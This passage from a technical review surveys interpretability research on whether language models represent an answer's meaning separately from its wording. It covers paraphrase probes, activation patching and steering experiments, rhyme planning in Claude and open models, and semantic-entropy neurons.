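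With the meaning vector removed, the researchers could still identify a sentence's paraphrase 66% of the time. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, so most of what identifies a paraphrase survives the removal. Some of this may be shared vocabulary, since the original and its paraphrase could have up to 65% of their words in common. Together, the grammar and meaning vectors account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the hidden states in the middle layers. After the researchers subtracted the average state of all sentences, the two vectors were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.1.

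Smaller models gave similar results. Removing the meaning vector left the pattern probe's accuracy unchanged in Qwen2-7b (82%) and Gemma3-12b (86%), but the share of paraphrases found fell from 91% to 66% in Qwen and from 55% to 42% in Gemma. Removing the grammar vector cut the probe's accuracy to 1% in both and again made paraphrases slightly easier to find. The layers where paraphrases were most similar varied more between models. In Gemma, similarity peaked much earlier and then fell to its lowest point, so it is not safe to assume that a new model represents meaning in its middle layers.

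### Separate directions without separate neurons

Acevedo and colleagues computed a different meaning vector for every sentence. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, instead looked for one division of the hidden state that would work for all sentences. They multiply the state $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and split the result into three blocks:

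$$Qh = [\,z_{\text{grammar}},\; z_{\text{meaning}},\; z_{\text{rest}}\,]$$

The type of transformation allowed for $Q$ determines which kind of separation it can find. A permutation only reorders the numbers in the state, so it succeeds if grammar and meaning use different neurons. An orthogonal transformation rotates the state and can find separate directions at right angles. An invertible transformation can also stretch and skew the state, so the directions can meet at any angle.

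Saha and colleagues trained $Q$ on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence that had the same structure but different words. Training pulled paraphrases together in the meaning block and sentences with the same structure together in the grammar block. They tested it on 627 sentences from another source. The meaning test was to find one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same grammar, and the grammar test was to find one sentence with the same grammar among 70 paraphrases. Selectivity is $(a-b)/a$, where $a$ is the accuracy with the block meant for the test and $b$ is the accuracy with the other block. Accuracies of 80% and 20% give a selectivity of 0.75, and equal accuracies give zero.

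| Transformation | Pythia-410M, grammar | Pythia-410M, meaning | GPT-2 XL, grammar | GPT-2 XL, meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Individual neurons in these models are hardly specialised, but rotating the hidden state reveals parts that are fairly selective for grammar or meaning. In Pythia-410M, stretching and skewing the state as well isolated meaning no better than rotation alone. In GPT-2 XL, grammar and meaning were separable at every layer, which suggests that a model can keep them apart within a single layer.

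Training the transformation could itself create the separation, since $Q$ has about a million adjustable numbers for Pythia-410M. Testing on new sentences rules out simple memorisation, and Saha and colleagues ran further controls on other kinds of network. When they shuffled the labels for an image model, selectivity fell almost to zero. The method also failed to separate an image's exact content from its category, which is the correct result because the content determines the category. They didn't run these controls on language models, where the meaning block can succeed more easily because paraphrases often share words.

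A separation that appears only after a rotation is just as real for the model, because each layer multiplies the hidden state by its own learned matrices and can pick out a direction that spans several neurons as easily as a single neuron. Saha and colleagues didn't test whether a language model does this. They only tested which sentences each block could find. In a small recurrent network trained to judge motion or colour, they found a direction that predicted the strength of the motion well ($R^2$ of 0.77), but erasing it changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

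### Grammar that depends on the words

Even a selective grammar block may not represent grammar in the abstract. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover which words in newspaper sentences depend on which others. They scored 42 grammatical relations separately, such as the one between a verb and its object. In the older model BERT, a probe recovered a relation less often when the words that governed it varied more in meaning. Each extra bit of entropy in those words lowered recovery by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for the distance between the related words. Four other models showed the same effect. This variety should matter little if the models represented a relation the same way whatever the words.

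Grammar can also change the answer. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, report that a model answered "France" to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the grammar of "Where is Paris located?" They also trained OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas, using a different sentence structure for each area. The 13-billion-parameter model then completed 94% of facts correctly in the structure it had seen them in, and 40% in a structure from another area. Swapping key words for their opposites while keeping the structure lowered its score only to 93%. Random words of the right parts of speech lowered it to 13%, so the "France" example is not typical. Because the researchers deliberately tied subject to structure in the training data, the result shows that a model can learn to mix grammar with meaning, but doesn't measure how much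 ordinary models do.

### Rewording and the state before the answer

Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, measured how much the hidden state just before an answer changes with wording and with meaning. They used models that take images as well as text. Each prompt showed an image and two captions, A and B, and asked which fits better. One caption was correct, and the other was either a rewording of it or a version with a different object, attribute, relation or word order.

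The analysis took the hidden state just before the letter and measured its distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from a reference state for the correct caption. It included only the items on which the model preferred the correct caption to the altered one in both orders, which were 79–85% of the 11,522 items.

| Model | Distance after rewording | Distance after a change of meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
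| Qwen3VL-2B | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 0.065 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.136 | 0.266 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.0003 | 0.0096 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.003 | 0.041 |

A change of meaning moved the state further in every model. But rewording was far from harmless in the two larger Qwen models, where it moved the state about half as far. In Gemma it moved the state only 3% as far. (Zhao and colleagues report the layer where the altered captions had the strongest effect, so other layers may show smaller gaps.)

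When the second caption is a rewording, both captions fit the image and either letter is acceptable, but when its meaning changes, only one letter is right. A change in meaning could therefore move the state further because the model favours one letter more strongly. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the model's preference between the letters and for word overlap, and the extra distance remained positive in all five models, though it fell from 0.038 to 0.011 in InternVL3-2B. Even so, a state could encode that two captions disagree without encoding what either means. The model also picks the correct caption every time, so the distances reflect the meaning of an option it rejects.

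Models that answer questions about speech provide more direct evidence that a direction can keep its effect when the prompt is reworded. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026) used prompts with one wording to fit directions that represent which question is being asked, then applied those directions to paraphrased prompts. In the MOSS model, the effect on next-token scores was 2.15 with the original wording and 2.12 and 1.97 with two paraphrases. Changing the wording while asking about the same event also had some effect in several conditions, so the directions weren't entirely independent of wording.

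*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) looked for information at the last prompt token that stays the same across prompt formats. Each prompt gave examples of a relation, such as hot → cold and big → small, and then a new word, such as "clean". The prompts covered seven relations in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice.

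The attention heads in each of four Llama and Qwen models were ranked in two ways. One ranking measured how much a head's output raised the probability of the right answer when copied into a prompt with scrambled examples. The other measured how consistently a head's outputs grouped prompts by relation, regardless of format. In each model, the two rankings had at most one head in common among their top ten.

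In Llama 3.1 70B, the heads with the largest effect on the answer behaved somewhat like the four-string example. Their combined outputs for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while their outputs for different relations in the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90. The other heads grouped prompts mainly by relation, with some trace of the format. The pre-answer state can therefore contain a fairly format-independent record of the task even when the parts that most affect the answer depend on the format. However, this record identifies the relation "opposite", which is part of the question, not the answer "dirty".

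### From sentences read to answers not yet written

Most of this evidence concerns text that is already in the prompt. When a model reads a sentence, its hidden states can draw on every word of it, but the pre-answer state has no answer to draw on. It contains the meaning of the question and perhaps that of the answer, and the two are easy to confuse. If we averaged the hidden states for translations of "What is the capital of France?", as Acevedo and colleagues do for translations of a sentence, we would get a vector for the question, which would identify Paris only because the question does.

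To get a vector for the answer, one would average over different questions that share it, such as "What is the capital of France?", "Which city is the Louvre in?" and "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" To get a vector for the wording, one would average over questions with many different answers that all ask for the same format. If $\bar h_{a,f}$ is the average pre-answer state for answer $a$ in format $f$, we can write

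$$\bar h_{a,f} = \mu + A_a + F_f + I_{a,f}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $A_a$ the contribution of the answer, $F_f$ that of the format, and $I_{a,f}$ whatever depends on the particular combination. If the model adds the answer and the format as separate vectors, $I$ is zero. In the four-string example, $A$, $F$ and $I$ each account for a third of the variation. The size of $I$ therefore measures how far the answer and the format are entangled, provided that each average covers enough questions to keep noise low.

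The answer vectors should then work on new questions and on a format left out of the averages, and removing the vector for Paris should make Paris harder to decode than removing the vector for Lyon does. At least two of the formats should start with words that don't reveal the answer, or $A$ may represent only the first token. The signal may also be weaker than in whole sentences. Acevedo and colleagues found similar but less pronounced patterns when they informally tried using only a sentence's last token.

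Rewording a prompt can also change the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B one counting task in five phrasings. The model answered 14 for one phrasing, 8 for two, and 10, the correct answer, for the other two. On entry to a late layer, the leading number was 10 for two phrasings and 8 for the other three. Two prompts that mean the same to a reader may therefore produce different hidden states because they lead to different answers. To account for this, researchers would have to sample answers to every question in every format and label each state with the answers the model gives from it.

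## Changing the meaning or the wording from inside the model

If a model stores the meaning of its answer apart from the wording, a researcher should be able to change either one without changing the other. Editing the part that holds the meaning should turn "Paris" into "Lyon" and "It's Paris" into "It's Lyon". Editing the part that holds the wording should turn "Paris" into "It's Paris".

A model that stores "Paris", "It's Paris", "Lyon" and "It's Lyon" as four separate strings would fail this test. An edit designed for short answers could swap the stored probabilities of "Paris" and "Lyon" without affecting answers that begin with "It's", which would still name Paris 80% of the time. A successful edit also shows that the information can affect the output.

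### How to edit a hidden state

Activation patching takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "What is the capital of Germany?", and save the hidden state at one position and layer.
2. Run it on a target prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?"
3. At the matching position and layer, replace the target's hidden state with the saved one, and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the answer has moved from Paris towards Berlin.

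Copying a hidden state transfers everything in it, so the two prompts should differ only in the property being tested. Repeating the copy at each layer shows where that property enters the state.

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead. A simple way to get one is to average the states for two sets of prompts, A and B, and take the difference:

$$\tilde h = h + m\,(\bar h_B - \bar h_A)$$

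The number $m$ sets the strength. In a more elaborate method, researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and ideally each responds to one concept, so a researcher can turn a single concept up or down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million such features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, but it answered Sacramento after they replaced its "Texas" features with "California" features.

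### Changing the language and keeping the concept

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching on word translation. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of this kind, the result depended on the layer:

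| Layer of the copied state | What the model then favours |
| --- | --- |
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the edit |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Around layers 12 to 16, the pre-answer state contains the output language but not yet the concept. Copying the state at these layers changes the wording of the answer but keeps its meaning. From layer 16 on, copying it changes both, so this experiment can't show whether the language and the concept occupy separate parts of the state.

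No layer produced "book" in Chinese, the output that would have changed the meaning and kept the language. Dumas and colleagues got that output only by patching a different position, the end of the word to be translated. That word is part of the question, and in translation the question and the answer share a meaning, so the experiment can't distinguish a stored answer from a stored question.

They also tested whether the concept at that position is tied to a language. If a state is the sum of a concept vector $z_C$ and a language vector $z_\ell$, averaging over $k$ languages keeps the concept intact:

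$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

The model translated a concept into Chinese better when researchers inserted the average of its hidden states from five source prompts than when they inserted the state from a single prompt. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B, improved in the same way. If meaning and wording were entangled, the average should have been a mixture that the models couldn't use well.

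However, one of the five source prompts gave the word in Chinese, so the model may sometimes have copied it. A further experiment, in which the model defined the inserted concept, partly addresses this concern. For definitions in English and French, the averages came from prompts in other languages, and the definitions were about as good as those the model wrote when asked directly.

Lindsey and colleagues made a more complete set of changes. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small", and edited three things separately:

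| Edit | Where | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace "opposite" with "synonym" | Last prompt token, middle layers | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Replace "small" with "hot" | The word "small", early layers | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Replace the language | Last prompt token, first few layers | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. Two of the edits acted on the pre-answer state. One changed the answer but kept the language, and the other changed the language but kept the answer. This is close to what we would expect if the model stored meaning separately from wording. But the answer was the next token, and the first edit changed it by changing what was being asked for.

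The languages share only part of the mechanism. Of 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. English also seems to be the default output, because the features for "large" often promote the English word more strongly than its translations.

Changing an answer's language, like changing its grammar, alters the wording but keeps the meaning. But language is probably easier to separate from meaning than grammar is. Almost every word of a prompt indicates its language, and almost every word of the answer depends on it, so it would be useful for a model to represent language as a single property. Grammar is also more closely tied to content. An active sentence usually starts with whoever acts and a passive one with whatever they act on, so the choice between them affects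 which part of the answer comes first.

The answers in these tests were also single words. The results therefore suggest that the model represents a concept separately from the vocabulary of a particular language, but they are weaker evidence that it represents an answer separately from whether it is phrased as "Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The order in which language and concept appear may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order for factual questions.

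### Planning a rhyme

Researchers can use rhyming couplets to test whether a model prepares a word several tokens before writing it. If the prompt ends with the line break after the first line, the second line is the answer, and the hidden states at that line break are the ones the model has just before it starts to write.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison with "like" and wrote a line leading to "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the probability of the final word changed only if they did so at the line break.

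They then added the model's feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line often changed to suit the new ending. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had written about a peaceful night, but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends with "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

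This is strong evidence that a model can prepare a later word and fit the line to it, but weaker evidence that the model holds meaning apart from wording, because a rhyme depends on how a word sounds. For example, "rabbit" and "bunny" mean nearly the same thing, but only "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it".

Planning of this kind is much harder to find in open models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words with different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the hidden states from one run into the other, either at the rhyme word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line took the copied rhyme. These are the results when they copied all layers at once:

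| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Copying the hidden states of every layer at the rhyme word is almost the same as changing that word in the prompt, so success there isn't evidence of planning. Copying them at the line break clearly changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in other models, even where probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line.

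In Gemma-3-27B, copying one layer at a time worked best at layer 33, where 63% of the lines took the copied rhyme (95% interval 48–78%). Around layer 30, influence over the rhyme shifted from the rhyme word to the line break. Five attention heads carried most of the information between the two positions. When Ma and Rui changed only the rhyme word and passed the effect through those heads, 57% of the lines took the new rhyme, while none did when they used randomly chosen heads.

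They also replaced the state at the rhyme word with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These replacements didn't often produce the target rhyme, so the effect doesn't come from simply disturbing the model. The main weakness is the small number of prompts. Each percentage comes from five pairs with 20 completions per pair, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The prompts also supplied the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment couldn't show whether a planned rhyme changes how the line begins.

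Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found a similar division with steering vectors. In 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they could change the rhyme by steering at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

To test whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, and had the model complete what remained. Every model produced the rhyme more often than chance, which would not be expected if nothing in the line led to it. Lines written under steering led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

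Hanna and Ameisen got less favourable results for Qwen3. When they steered with rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, but the words written under steering made that rhyme no more likely than the original words did. The two studies may disagree because Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, which could hide any help from the words before it, whereas Maar and colleagues stopped steering before that point.

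The open models may prepare a sound more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models between "light" and "night", which rhyme. Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude 3.5 Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the main example, adding a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 0.457, but only when it was added at the final prompt token. The prompt ended with "And found a hidden passage", so the rhyme word came next and the model had nothing left to plan. A July 2026 correction adds that the same edit at the line break has no effect in these models.

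Newer Claude models may still plan their rhymes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that turns hidden states into readable text. The text for Claude Opus 4.6 showed "rabbit" as the planned ending of a couplet before the model wrote it.

### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, which is closer to the Paris example. They chose pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". For each noun, they averaged the hidden states over 13 questions with that answer. They used the difference between the two averages as the steering vector, at a strength of 1.5. The prompts included two solved examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which set the form of the answer.

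Steering towards "heart" in a question about an eye made the model use "heart" and "a" more often. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. But on questions that clearly pointed to one noun, steering produced the target noun much less often than a question about that noun did. Steering worked better on questions that either noun could answer.

The vector may represent the topic of the questions as well as their answer, because questions about the heart share much more than the word "heart". The edit also came slightly before the pre-answer state, at the question mark or a neighbouring token, before "Answer:". Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position where steering worked best, so a typical edit would have a smaller effect.

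Hanna and Ameisen edited features at the last prompt token. After "Someone who handles financial records is", they found features for "accountant" in the Qwen3 models. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely on examples the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely on examples it had got wrong, while multiplying random features didn't help. The effect was much weaker when they froze all the other features, so the "accountant" features seem to influence "an" largely through intermediate features that promote the article.

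These experiments show that a later word can affect the first word of an answer. But the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun rather than its meaning, since "an accountant" and "a bookkeeper" could describe the same person. To choose "an", the model needs to favour a particular word, so the experiments are as much evidence of early wording as of early meaning.

The choice between "is" and "are" depends more directly on the content. Maar and colleagues gave Gemma3 27B questions such as how many keys remain after four of seven are lost, with an answer beginning "Now there". Steering from 3 towards 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb in 52.8% of cases but never produced the number 3. The steering vector could therefore change the verb without producing the matching number.

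Steering towards 1 worked far better for the question about the keys. The model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1". So the steering must have done more than change the verb, which suggests that the vector carries some information about the number.

No published experiment appears to have edited the hidden state at the last prompt token in a way that changes the answer in both short and full-sentence replies but preserves the form of each. One could fit a steering vector that changes Paris to Lyon on prompts that ask for one word, then apply it unchanged to prompts that ask for a sentence. If the model stores meaning separately from wording, the sentence should keep its structure and name Lyon. A second vector, fitted on questions about other countries to turn short answers into full sentences,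 should lengthen the answer without changing the city. Random vectors of the same size should have neither effect.

### Changing the model's uncertainty

Han, Kossen and colleagues, in *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, looked for the neurons that carry semantic entropy. They trained linear probes with an L1 penalty, which adds the sizes of the probe's weights to its loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

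The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe keeps only the most useful neurons. Probes that used a very small set of neurons predicted semantic entropy as well as probes that used all of them. The researchers also report that intervening on these neurons changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers.

A mechanism that has nothing to do with meaning can change semantic entropy. Suppose a model answers Paris 80% of the time and Lyon 20%, and independently uses a plain wording 80% of the time and a hedged one 20%. Halving all the scores that go into the softmax makes both splits about 67 to 33. Semantic entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.64 nats, and the entropy of the wording rises by the same amount.

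Models contain neurons that work roughly this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons", which act on the final normalisation step and in effect scale down the scores for all tokens. An intervention would show that a neuron controls uncertainty about meaning in particular only if it changed how often the model names each city without changing the split between wordings.

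In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues found that as a model reads a prompt, a few neurons, sometimes only one, encode whether the question is ambiguous. A model can give several different answers to an ambiguous question even if it can answer each reading correctly. A neuron that affects semantic entropy could therefore encode the question's ambiguity rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

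### Whether the model normally works this way

A strong edit can push a hidden state outside its normal range, where the model may behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. Lindsey and colleagues set the "synonym" features to six times their usual activation, and the answer began to change only at about four times. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied their new rhyme features by seven. Patching avoids such extreme values because the copied state comes from a real run, but it can still create an unusual combination, such as a line break prepared for "fear" after a line ending in "fright". Disturbance alone is unlikely to explain results as specific as a chosen rhyme or a synonym in the right language, but it could make a minor influence look like a major one.

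The choice of examples is a greater concern for the results on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are a biased sample of successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the features may not have captured its plan.

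Even a natural-looking edit shows only that information at some position can change the output. Ma and Rui acknowledge that their own result does not settle whether Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information at the line break in ordinary writing, or whether the state there matters only when someone replaces it. The same doubt applies to the layer swaps that Pochinkov and colleagues tested in a blank prompt.

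Blocking attention to a token tests whether the model depends on the information there. Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme well with both blocked. With only one blocked, it still rhymed well and wrote lines that led up to the rhyme, though the lines did so most reliably when neither was blocked. The line break seems to contribute to ordinary writing in this model, but the model can largely do without it if later tokens can still attend to the rhyme word.
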